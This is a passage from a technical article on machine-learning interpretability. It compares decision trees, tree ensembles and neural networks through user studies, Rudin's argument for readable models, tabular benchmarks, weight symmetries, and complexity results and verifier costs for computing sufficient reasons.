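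Checking a reason is harder in an ensemble than in a single tree because an ensemble has many more ways to reach an output. In a single tree, a program goes through the leaves with the opposite output. In an ensemble, that output can come from any compatible combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations, which a computer can go through quickly, but a hundred such trees have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

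Bassan and colleagues prove that all the tasks stay hard even if the size of each tree has a fixed limit. If the number of trees is fixed instead, every task in the table except finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. This is good advice for a program that computes explanations, but not for a person who wants to read the trees.

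These results concern the worst case, but for particular decisions, programs can translate the ensemble into logical formulas and give them to a general-purpose solver, which often finds a reason. Some questions about the model as a whole are also easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) considers sets of features that settle the output with a given probability, averaged over a fixed dataset. A program can find such a set in polynomial time, even for an ensemble or a neural network, if the set only has to contain no superfluous features and need not be the smallest possible. The same task for a single applicant is NP-hard. A lender could therefore learn which features its model generally relies on but be unable to work out why it refused a particular person.

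### How well people read trees

People make mistakes even with small trees. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 researchers, staff and students in computing, 52 of whom completed every task. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. When participants had to follow a path and name the class, 97.6% of the answers were correct. Another task was close to finding a contrastive explanation: to move an animal to a different class, participants had to say which of its features would have to change, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant. Here 87.7% of the answers were correct, with 96% for experts in data mining and 83% for students. In the hardest task, spotting an unusual property such as a bird that cannot fly, the students' score fell to 64%.

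How quickly people answered, and how difficult they found the question, depended more on the depth of the leaf they had to reach than on the total number of leaves. This supports judging a tree by the length of its paths, at least when the reader has only one case to explain.

Neural networks are harder for people to work through, even when they are tiny. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to calculate the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a neural network with three neurons in its middle layer, and then to say what each model would do after a small change to the input. They analysed the answers of the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

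| Model | Correct output | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, only about 54% of participants worked out the tree's first output. The 54% accuracy on the network after the change is statistically no better than guessing, although participants had no space to redo the calculation for that question. Accuracy on the trees fell as the number of steps rose. Some people needed more than half an hour for the network.

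The same rules can be easier to understand in a format other than a tree diagram. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, tested trees, written rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid. Business students with no experience of any of these formats had to classify cases, check statements against a model and decide whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables. The best format also depends on the reader's experience. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people had to predict what a computer-controlled agent would do. Overall they did better with a tree than with a description in words, but those with little background in computing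 did better with a description.

People also don't notice when they understand a tree less well. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) described trees for heart disease risk to 49 members of the public and asked them to pick out the features that mattered. When the description covered a whole tree, participants misjudged 19% of the features for an easy tree with 6 leaves and 30% for a harder one with 10, but their ratings of how well they understood the explanation hardly changed.

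The harder descriptions also contained conditions that suggested the opposite outcome, which the researchers introduced with "even if". For example, a patient might be at high risk because of high cholesterol, "even if" not a heavy smoker. About half of the participants or more left such conditions out, which the researchers counted as an error. For a single patient, leaving them out may have been the better answer. In the paper's example tree, heavy smokers are also at high risk, so the smoking condition is unnecessary for a patient with high cholesterol.

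### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

Someone who can follow a model may still not use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum rather than a tree. Each participant saw a version with two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. The versions predicted the same price for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

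People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who didn't, even though the weights showed the cause of the mistake. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the unusual layout. The last experiment supports this, because the difference between the groups nearly disappeared when a message pointed out the layout.

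None of this justifies hiding the weights. An auditor looking for discrimination has a different job from a buyer estimating a price, and has more time for it. But a lender can't assume its staff will catch bad decisions just because they can read the model.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Despite these difficulties, some researchers think that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can read. The best-known statement of this view is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are always less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income, she finds that simple models often do about as well as boosted trees and deep networks. If so, developers can replace the black box instead of relying on a doubtful post hoc explanation.

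Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a learning algorithm found. They predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everyone else. Such a list is a tree in which each question either ends in a leaf or leads to the next question. Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. It is also harder to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

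Rudin also argues that readable models can lead to better accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

COMPAS is a favourable case for Rudin's argument. Whether somebody gets arrested depends on many things that no court form records, so a complicated model may find little that a simple one misses. The three rules are therefore a good replacement for COMPAS, but their success there doesn't show that three rules would do as well where the data contain more to learn. Rudin's claim is also about what often happens, and she allows that some high-stakes problem might need a black box, although she had not come across one.

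### Optimal sparse trees and the Rashomon set

Comparisons between trees and newer models can be unfair to trees because they often use CART, whose greedy search can miss the best tree. Newer algorithms take the cost that CART uses only for pruning,

error rate + α × number of leaves

and search for the tree that minimises it among all possible trees.

The Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT) algorithm does the full search. It avoids building most trees by calculating limits on how good they could be. If the finished part of a tree already has a higher combined penalty for errors and leaves than the best complete tree found so far, the algorithm skips every tree that contains that part, because none of them can be the best. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the resulting trees are smaller than greedy ones and similarly accurate, but training takes significantly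 longer.

"Optimal" refers only to the training data. Sivaprasad and colleagues used GOSDT to build a heart disease tree with 19 leaves. It correctly classified 90.9% of the patients in the training data and 85% of new ones.

Rudin has another reason to expect that a good readable model exists. Many datasets have a large set of models that are almost equally accurate, which researchers call the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read.

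The ten loans from the toy example have a very small Rashomon set. Let α be 0.04. The full tree has five leaves and makes no errors, so its penalized error is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. The pruned tree, which tests only the record and the income, has three leaves and gets one loan in ten wrong, so its penalized error is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. If the lender accepts any tree whose penalized error is within 0.03 of the lowest, exactly four trees qualify. Two of them apply the original lending rule and differ only in the order of the questions. The other two approve exactly the applicants with a clean record and a steady income.

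So the lender can choose a simpler model with almost no loss of accuracy, as Rudin hopes. But the simpler rule refuses B a loan that the other rule would approve. B can read the exact reason for the refusal, "no steady income", and still not learn that the lender had an equally defensible alternative. A larger Rashomon set gives developers more readable models to choose from, but it also makes their choice harder to justify to the people it affects.

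### What more complex models gain on tables

For years, boosted trees were the standard choice for tabular data, which come in rows and columns like a bank's loan records. Neural networks have now caught up. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such data that its maintainers keep updating with new models. It covers 51 datasets and ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a higher rating means more wins against the other competitors. The table gives some results from one of the TabArena rankings in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new model for tabular data. The developers tuned each model's settings to the dataset.

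| Model | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1,158 |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1,146 |
| TabM | neural network | 1,139 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1,090 |
| Random forest | voting trees | 940 |
| Linear model | weighted sum | 918 |

The numbers are comparable only within one ranking. In another table in the same report, RealMLP has a rating of 1,406.

The leaders today are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. A lender gives the network its past loans together with a new application, and the network outputs a prediction without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its network, in a single pass, beats every other model on TabArena, including carefully tuned ensembles. A version that does extra computation for each prediction leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, which corresponds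 to winning on about three datasets out of four.

These models are even harder to audit than a boosted ensemble because the lender's decision rule depends on both the network's weights and the whole table of past loans, and is not stored as a separate model. Adding or removing some old loans can therefore change the rule without changing any weights.

Complex models clearly win more often in the rankings, but this is not enough to refute Rudin, because Elo scores depend on wins and not on margins. CatBoost is 240 points ahead of the linear model, so it should win on about 80% of the datasets and the linear model on the other 20%. CatBoost could be winning by ten percentage points or by a tenth of one, and only the first would be a strong reason to give up a readable model. The random forest, which nobody can read, is only 22 points ahead of the linear model, so the two are nearly level.

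*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists EBMs and logistic regression among TabArena's competitors, but no single decision tree, optimal or otherwise, so the rankings also leave out the model that matters most for this question. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares readable models on 216 datasets but includes no black box. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, most of the readable models performed about equally well, with a slight advantage for EBMs. On the 137 datasets with numeric outcomes, EBMs and models that search for a formula clearly beat single trees. A tree is therefore not always the best choice for a developer who wants a readable model.

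Rudin could also rightly object that TabArena fixes the data in advance, which rules out improving the data as her team did in its work on the electrical grid. But developers can also use a complex model to help clean up data.

A sensible lender would train a small optimal tree, an EBM and a strong black box on its own data and compare their accuracy. If the black box is barely more accurate, the lender has little excuse for using it. If it is much more accurate, the lender has to weigh the additional loans a readable model would get wrong against losing the ability to give reasons for its decisions.

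### Images and text

For images and text, no tree small enough to read comes close to the accuracy of a neural network. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. She proposes building some interpretability into the networks rather than replacing them with trees. For instance, a network could compare a new image with earlier cases.

Trees fail here because they test individual features, such as single pixels or words. A path with 20 single-pixel tests covers at most 20 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. If the same digit appears slightly further to the right, most of those pixels change, and the tree needs other branches to recognise it. Similarly, a tree that tests which words occur can't distinguish "the bank sued the borrower" from "the borrower sued the bank". It could test the position of each word instead, but then one extra word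 at the start of the sentence would shift all the others.

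## Why a neural network's weights do not read as reasons

A small neural network can apply the toy lending rule just as exactly as a tree. As before, N, I, S and G stand for a clean record, a steady income, savings and a guarantor. The network adds up the same points as the ensemble of four one-question trees,

s = 3N + 2I + S + G

and then computes

output = relu(s − 4) − relu(s − 5)

The function relu(z) = max(0, z) leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. An output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

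The network has two neurons, called "over-4" and "over-5" because they measure how far the points exceed 4 and 5. Each neuron has its own copy of the weights 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a bias, which is a constant that it adds to the weighted sum (−4 for over-4 and −5 for over-5). The output step multiplies the over-4 neuron's result by 1 and the over-5 neuron's result by −1. The network therefore consists of 12 numbers.

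| Applicant | s | Over-4 neuron | Over-5 neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (has everything) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B (lacks only a steady income) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (on paper, only a clean record and a guarantor) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (has nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reasons are easy to get out of this network. Approval takes 5 points, which nobody can reach without a clean record. A clean record and a steady income are worth exactly 5, and so are a clean record, savings and a guarantor. These are the same two sufficient reasons the tree gave for A.

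The toy model is readable because its four inputs have names and a single weighted sum of them determines the decision. In a large network, the inputs are often pixels or pieces of words, and each weighted sum feeds into thousands of others, through dozens of layers.

### Nearly every weight takes part in every decision

The tree takes two questions to approve applicant A and at most four for any applicant. The network uses all 12 of its numbers for every applicant. Networks that do this are called dense, and large dense networks also use all their numbers for every input.

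Gemma 4 31B was the highest-ranked dense open model on a popular leaderboard in June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 29.29 billion weights for its matrix multiplications, which are weighted sums done in bulk. Gemma uses these weights for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. A person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 900 years to process a single token. Some of the products don't affect the result, for instance because a later neuron outputs 0, but the person would only find out which ones during the calculation.

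Most of the leading open models are now a partial exception, because they use only some of their weights for each token. These mixture-of-experts models have many layers that contain a set of smaller networks, the "experts", and a gating function that sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open example, has 47 billion weights and uses about 13 billion per token, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a shift since then to more and smaller experts and a smaller active share. Mistral Large 4 uses 52 billion of its trillion weights, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release up to late July 2026 according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion.

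The share of weights used for each token has fallen from about 28% in Mixtral to under 4% in Kimi K3, but the number used has grown eightfold.

Like a question in a tree, the gating function sends a case one way rather than another, but it does so by applying more learned weights to numbers that have no labels. Kimi's model card lists 896 experts, of which the model selects 16 per token, and 92 of the 93 layers have experts. Each of those layers has about 7 × 10³³ possible selections. A list of the experts that handled a token is therefore a poor substitute for a path through a tree.

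### The intermediate results have no names

Each step of a tree's path tests a named feature, whereas a network's intermediate results are outputs of neurons, and training determines what they measure. The neurons in the toy network have names only because somebody chose their weights by hand.

Another pair of neurons would lead to the same sixteen decisions:

- relu(N + I − 1)
- relu(N + S + G − 2)

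The lender adds up the two results and approves anyone whose total is at least 1. The upper neuron is active only for applicants with both a clean record and a steady income, and the lower one only for those with a clean record, savings and a guarantor. Each neuron stands for one sufficient reason. Both are active for A, while only the lower one is active for B, so anyone who looked at them would see that A qualifies in two ways and B in one.

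Training could produce either network, or one with far messier neurons, because it compares the outputs with the right answers, and that comparison does not favour neurons that match a reason.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) presented evidence that a single neuron may not be the right unit to interpret. Using their methods, they found no difference between individual neurons in the higher layers and random weighted mixtures of those neurons. Later researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This may be because of superposition, in which concepts share neurons.

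Knowing the task doesn't guarantee that the intermediate results will make sense either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 is 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, although the inputs and the right answers had been clear from the start.

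A large language model also has far more intermediate results to name. Kimi K3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and each of its 93 layers updates that list. This produces about 667,000 numbers per token, not counting the calculations inside the layers.

### What a weight does depends on the other weights and the input

Savings have a weight of 1 in both of the toy's original neurons. The table shows how setting one or both of these weights to 0 affects A and B.

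| Savings weight set to 0 in | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| neither neuron | 1 | 1 |
| the over-4 neuron | 0 | 0 |
| the over-5 neuron | 2 | 1 |
| both neurons | 1 | 0 |

The two weights are equal and apply to the same feature, yet removing one makes the network refuse A the loan, and removing the other doubles A's output. Removing both leaves A's output unchanged. For an applicant without savings, removing either or both changes nothing, because both weights are multiplied by 0. How much the savings weight in the over-4 neuron contributes therefore depends on the applicant and on the other weights.

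Modern language models have this dependence built into most of their weights. Feed-forward blocks, the parts of a language model that process each token separately, typically hold about two thirds of the weights, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). In current models, these blocks compute two different weighted sums of the same input, pass one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiply the results:

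result = g × u

Here g is the "gate", the sum that has gone through the nonlinear function, and u is the other sum. If a weight in u multiplies an input of 2, increasing that weight by 0.1 raises u by 0.2 and changes the result by 0.2 × g. If g is 5, the result rises by 1. If g is 0, the result stays the same, and if g is slightly negative, which common gate functions allow, the result falls. The value of g depends on another set of weights and on the entire input to the block.

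Trees also have conditions that matter only in combination with others. The toy tree's question about a guarantor is irrelevant to applicants with a steady income, but a reader can see this because those applicants never reach the branch with that question. In a network, nothing next to a weight indicates when it matters. In a ReLU network, one can find which neurons are active for a given input and reduce the network to a weighted sum, but this sum is valid only for inputs that activate the same neurons.

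### Different weights can compute the same function

The size of a weight might still seem to be a rough guide to its importance. To see why it isn't, it helps to write out a layer of neurons and the weighted sum of their results:

output = a₁ relu(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ relu(w₂·x + b₂) + …

The input is x, and each neuron has incoming weights w, a bias b and an outgoing weight a. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two ways to change the weights and biases without changing the network's output for any input.

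Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's output, because it only changes the order of the terms in a sum. A layer of d neurons has d! possible orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1). Each expert in Kimi K3 has a middle layer of 3,072 neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. So "neuron 17" is an arbitrary label, and the neuron in the same position in another network may do something entirely different.

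The other is to rescale a neuron. For any positive number α, relu(αz) = α relu(z). One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. For the over-4 neuron this gives:

| | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight | Contribution for A | Contribution for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 2, 1, 1 | −4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After | 30, 20, 10, 10 | −40 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 |

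The savings weight in this neuron is now 10, and the clean-record weight in the over-5 neuron is still 3. The network still computes the same function, in which a clean record is worth three times as many points as savings. Someone who ranked the weights by size would wrongly conclude that savings matter more.

Within the rescaled neuron, the weight for a clean record is still three times the weight for savings, so comparing weights that enter the same neuron works in the toy example, where all the inputs are 0 or 1. The comparison fails if a lender enters income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, because the matching weight becomes a thousand times as large. It fails altogether in deeper layers, where the inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons that can be rescaled in the same way. Dividing an earlier neuron's outgoing weight by 10 divides one of the next neuron's incoming weights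 by 10 and leaves the rest unchanged.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that swapping works for any function, while rescaling works for relu but not for some others, such as the sigmoid. Rescaling also works in the gated blocks of language models, whatever function shapes g, because one can multiply all the weights in u by 10 and divide the outgoing weights by 10.

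Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points end up with weights that are far apart but functions that are similar, according to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023). The paper cites research suggesting that the weights may be close once the neurons are reordered to match. It also notes that nobody knows in which cases reordering neurons and rescaling weights are the only changes that preserve the function.

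Trees have a milder form of this problem, since trees that start with different questions can make the same decisions. But each path in a tree still guarantees a particular output, which the size of a single weight in a network does not.

### A weight is the sum of very many small updates

The toy tree starts with the question about defaults because that question had the best score on the ten training loans. Anyone with the data can recompute the scores in a few minutes.

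A weight usually starts as a random number, and training then changes it over and over:

final weight = starting value + update 1 + update 2 + update 3 + …

In the simplest method, each update is

−(learning rate) × (slope of the error)

The slope measures how much the error on the current batch of training cases would rise if this weight increased slightly and the others kept their current values. The learning rate is a small number that limits the size of the step. Because the other weights also change with every update, nobody can recompute the early updates from the finished network without repeating the training.

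These updates are based on a very large amount of data. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training a model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model then went through further training stages, including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

With the same data, starting values and order of cases, a developer could in principle repeat the whole training run and record every update to one weight. But the record would be a very long list of small numbers, each dependent on the state of the entire network at the time. Different starting values or a different order would also change which cases had the most influence, since a case the network already gets right barely changes the weights.

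At best, the developer can say that a slightly higher or lower value would not have reduced the training error, given all the other weights. If training has fully converged, this is true of every weight in the network, so it doesn't explain why any particular weight has the value it does.

Unlike the problems in the earlier parts of the chain from input to output, this one concerns where the weights came from. The philosopher Anders Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise divides the opacity of deep networks into two problems and argues that each stems from a single property of the networks.

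### How much is due to size?

Some of these difficulties would affect any model with billions of parts. No one could read a whole tree with 31 billion leaves, but if it were perfectly balanced, each case would pass through only about 35 questions. In a dense network, the computation for each case grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a large network is hard to follow even for a single case.

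The other causes are already present in the toy network. Its 12 numbers include weights whose effects depend on one another, and one can swap or rescale its neurons. They cause no difficulty there because a person can work through all sixteen possible applicants. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible applicants, too many to work through.

Trained networks become hard to understand long before they reach that size. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases), trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Their standard for full understanding is demanding, and partial accounts of much larger networks exist. Still, anyone could follow a case through a decision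 tree with 1,408 numbers, which would have at most about 700 questions if each took one number for the feature and one for the threshold.

A neural network can be readable: the weights of the network whose two neurons match the two sufficient reasons are as easy to read as a list of rules. Even decision trees share some of the faults of networks when they are combined in an ensemble, since every tree contributes to every decision. The usual neural network is hard to read because it combines a design that lets everything interact, training that rewards only correct outputs, and too many weights to check by hand.

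### Every weight is open to inspection

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can read every weight and intermediate result exactly, run the same input again, and change one number and then restore it. Sharkey and colleagues write that this level of access and control "is simply not possible in biological systems". For example, a bank can't rerun a loan officer's decision with one brain cell switched off. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, humans also have none of the three forms of transparency that the paper considers for models.

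Only people who have a network's weights can inspect them. Anyone can download those of Gemma 4 or Kimi K3, but outsiders often don't know how many weights a closed model has. For example, the table of leading models in Google DeepMind's report lists no size for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Similarly, an applicant who was refused a loan can't have the lender's network inspected unless the lender or a court gives an expert access.

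Experiments on weights can also mislead. Suppose an auditor of the toy network set the savings weight in the over-4 neuron to 0, and A's approval became a refusal. The auditor might conclude that A got the loan because of the savings. Setting the savings weight in the over-5 neuron to 0 as well would restore the approval and show that A never needed the savings. The auditor could try every pair of the toy network's 12 numbers, but Gemma 4 31B has more than 4 × 10²⁰ pairs of weights, so researchers first need a way to find which weights to test together.

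## What it costs to extract exact reasons or a tree from a network

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs, so their definitions apply to networks as well as trees, and finding them doesn't require understanding the weights. For the toy lending network, a person can find every reason by working through the sixteen possible applicants. For larger networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation, which complexity theory gives a way to compare across models.

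### Five levels of difficulty

Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here means the model and the case.

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. An example is "Could changing at most three facts flip this decision?", where the altered application is the proof.
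- coNP is the same for "no". If somebody asks whether certain facts guarantee approval, one refused applicant with those facts settles the matter.
- Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains the questions that would be in NP if the program could get instant answers to other NP questions along the way.
- #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP question has.

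A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any problem that is complete for one of the last four classes. Most researchers believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used these classes to test the common belief that trees are easier to explain than networks. It compared trees, multilayer ReLU networks and perceptrons (single weighted sums with a threshold).

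| Task | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that flips the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check whether a set of facts guarantees the output | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions of a set of facts that get a positive output | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

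The toy lending rule shows why perceptrons do so well on the first three tasks. The rule is a perceptron that approves anyone with 3N + 2I + S + G ≥ 5. To find the smallest reason for applicant A, who has all four advantages, a program sorts them by points and adds them from the largest down until the total reaches 5, which gives the clean record and the steady income. To find the smallest change, it removes the largest first. Without the clean record, A has only 4 points, too few for approval. This sorting doesn't work for a tree because the importance of one answer depends on the others.

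Counting completions, by contrast, is easier for a tree than for a perceptron. In a tree, a program can add them up leaf by leaf. In a perceptron, it has to count how many combinations of points reach the threshold, which is a version of the knapsack problem. Barceló and colleagues show that this becomes easy if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the toy rule, and that a program can otherwise approximate the count quickly. Neither small weights nor approximation makes counting easy for multilayer networks.

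The results for multilayer networks match those for tree ensembles, so by this measure a hundred boosted trees are as hard to explain as a neural network.

### Why checking a reason is easy in a tree and hard in a network

A program can check a reason in a tree with one pass through the leaves that have the opposite output. Applicant B's reason is the clean record, savings and guarantor together, and the program checks it against the three refusal leaves.

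A network has no list of refusal leaves, so the obvious method is to try every combination of the remaining facts. B has only two combinations, with and without a steady income, but each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number.

A cleverer method can often avoid most of this work, but probably not always, because a network can compute any logical formula. A neuron that computes relu(1 − x) turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is "not". A neuron that computes relu(x + y − 1) acts as "and", and one version of the lending network used such a neuron for "clean record and steady income". Combining these two gives "or".

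Suppose we turn a logic puzzle into a network that outputs 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else. For an input with output 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason only if the network outputs 0 for every input, which means that the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking reasons in every network would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any logic puzzle has a solution. Finding the smallest reason is harder still, because it means searching through many candidate sets and checking each one.

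These results already hold for networks with a few layers, so the standard complexity classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues found that the smallest change to an input that changes the output is harder to compute for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. The result applies only to networks whose weights have few digits and relies on a further unproven assumption.

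### What the theory leaves open

These are worst-case results. Some networks encode hard logic puzzles, so no method is likely to be fast for all networks, but a bank's network might be much easier. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability. A person may not understand a model even if a program can query it in a millisecond.

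Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for trees too, and it becomes harder when the reason only has to lead to the output with some minimum probability. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, showed that under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can distinguish even between two extreme cases. With 10,000 features, for example, one could be a tree where a set of ten facts leads to the output at least 75% of the time, and the other a tree where no set of fewer than 9,990 facts does so even 25% of the time.

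One difficulty is that adding a fact can lower the probability. Of the eight possible applicants with a clean record, five get the toy loan. Among those who, like B, also have no steady income, the share falls to one in four. A program that drops facts one at a time may therefore stop while the set still contains unnecessary facts.

Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this problem disappears when the probability is averaged over all cases. If we draw one toy applicant at random and then another with the same credit record, the two get the same decision about 77% of the time. This rises to 91% if they also match on income, and requiring a match on another feature can never reduce it. That is why dropping features one by one works for a whole dataset but not for a single applicant.

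The gap between explaining a whole dataset and explaining a single applicant is just as wide for contrastive explanations. If the features are independent, a simple method finds a dataset-wide set of features within a known factor of the smallest possible size, and this factor grows only logarithmically with the number of cases. For a single applicant, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any such factor unless P = NP.

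### What solvers can explain today

Researchers still compute reasons for individual decisions, using programs called verifiers, which try to prove that a network's output stays the same for every input in a given range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which drops features one at a time, like the one for shortening a tree's path. For a network, though, each check requires the verifier to solve an NP-hard problem.

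Verifiers commonly work by branch and bound. They first calculate rough bounds on the output over the whole range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron that could be on or off and checks each case separately. Each split can double the number of subproblems, so verifiers need a time limit.

The guarantee is also usually narrower than the one for trees, because it holds only while the free features stay within a small distance of their original values. For a loan, such a reason could show that the refusal stands as long as the applicant's income stays within a few per cent of its present level, but not whether it would stand if the income doubled. If no change within that distance alters the network's decision, the empty set counts as a sufficient reason, and the explanation names no features at all.

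De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) report how the required computation grows in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The table gives averages for 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1.

| Network | Neurons (approximate) | Allowed change in brightness | Time per image | Pixels in the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 neurons | 20 | 0.1 | 21 seconds | 71 |
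| Two layers of 50 neurons | 100 | 0.2 | 48 seconds | 83 |
| Small convolutional network | 24,600 | 0.25 | 10 minutes | 255 |
| Large convolutional network | 230,000 | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457 |

For the large network, on average 249 of the 457 pixels are in the reason only because the verifier couldn't determine whether they mattered. De Palma and colleagues list them separately from the 207 for which it found a change of output. In one example, the confirmed pixels showed a recognisable way of turning the digit into another. The averages cover only three images. The network's developers had also trained it to resist small changes, so an ordinary network of that size could be harder.

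A faster approach is to free many pixels at once, but this is risky if the program has checked them only one by one. For example, A would still get the loan without the income or without the savings, but not if both were missing. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a batch before freeing it. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, this method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels, while the leading earlier method took 185 seconds and left 338. Its reasons were smaller on three of the four networks in the main comparison and larger on the other. They still guarantee the output, but may contain pixels that a more exact verifier could have freed.

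The colour-image version of the large network in the table has 17.2 million weights and biases. Gemma 4 31B has about 1,800 times as many and a different design. De Palma and colleagues tested only ReLU networks on images. They expect that language, where one word can't change gradually into another, may need substantially different methods.

### Networks designed to give their reasons cheaply

Developers can choose a network that is easier to explain instead of improving the solver. In a neural additive model, each feature goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. As in an explainable boosting machine, one feature's value doesn't change another's contribution. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method that finds the smallest sufficient reason in such a model. The number of queries to the verifier grows only in proportion to the model's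 size.

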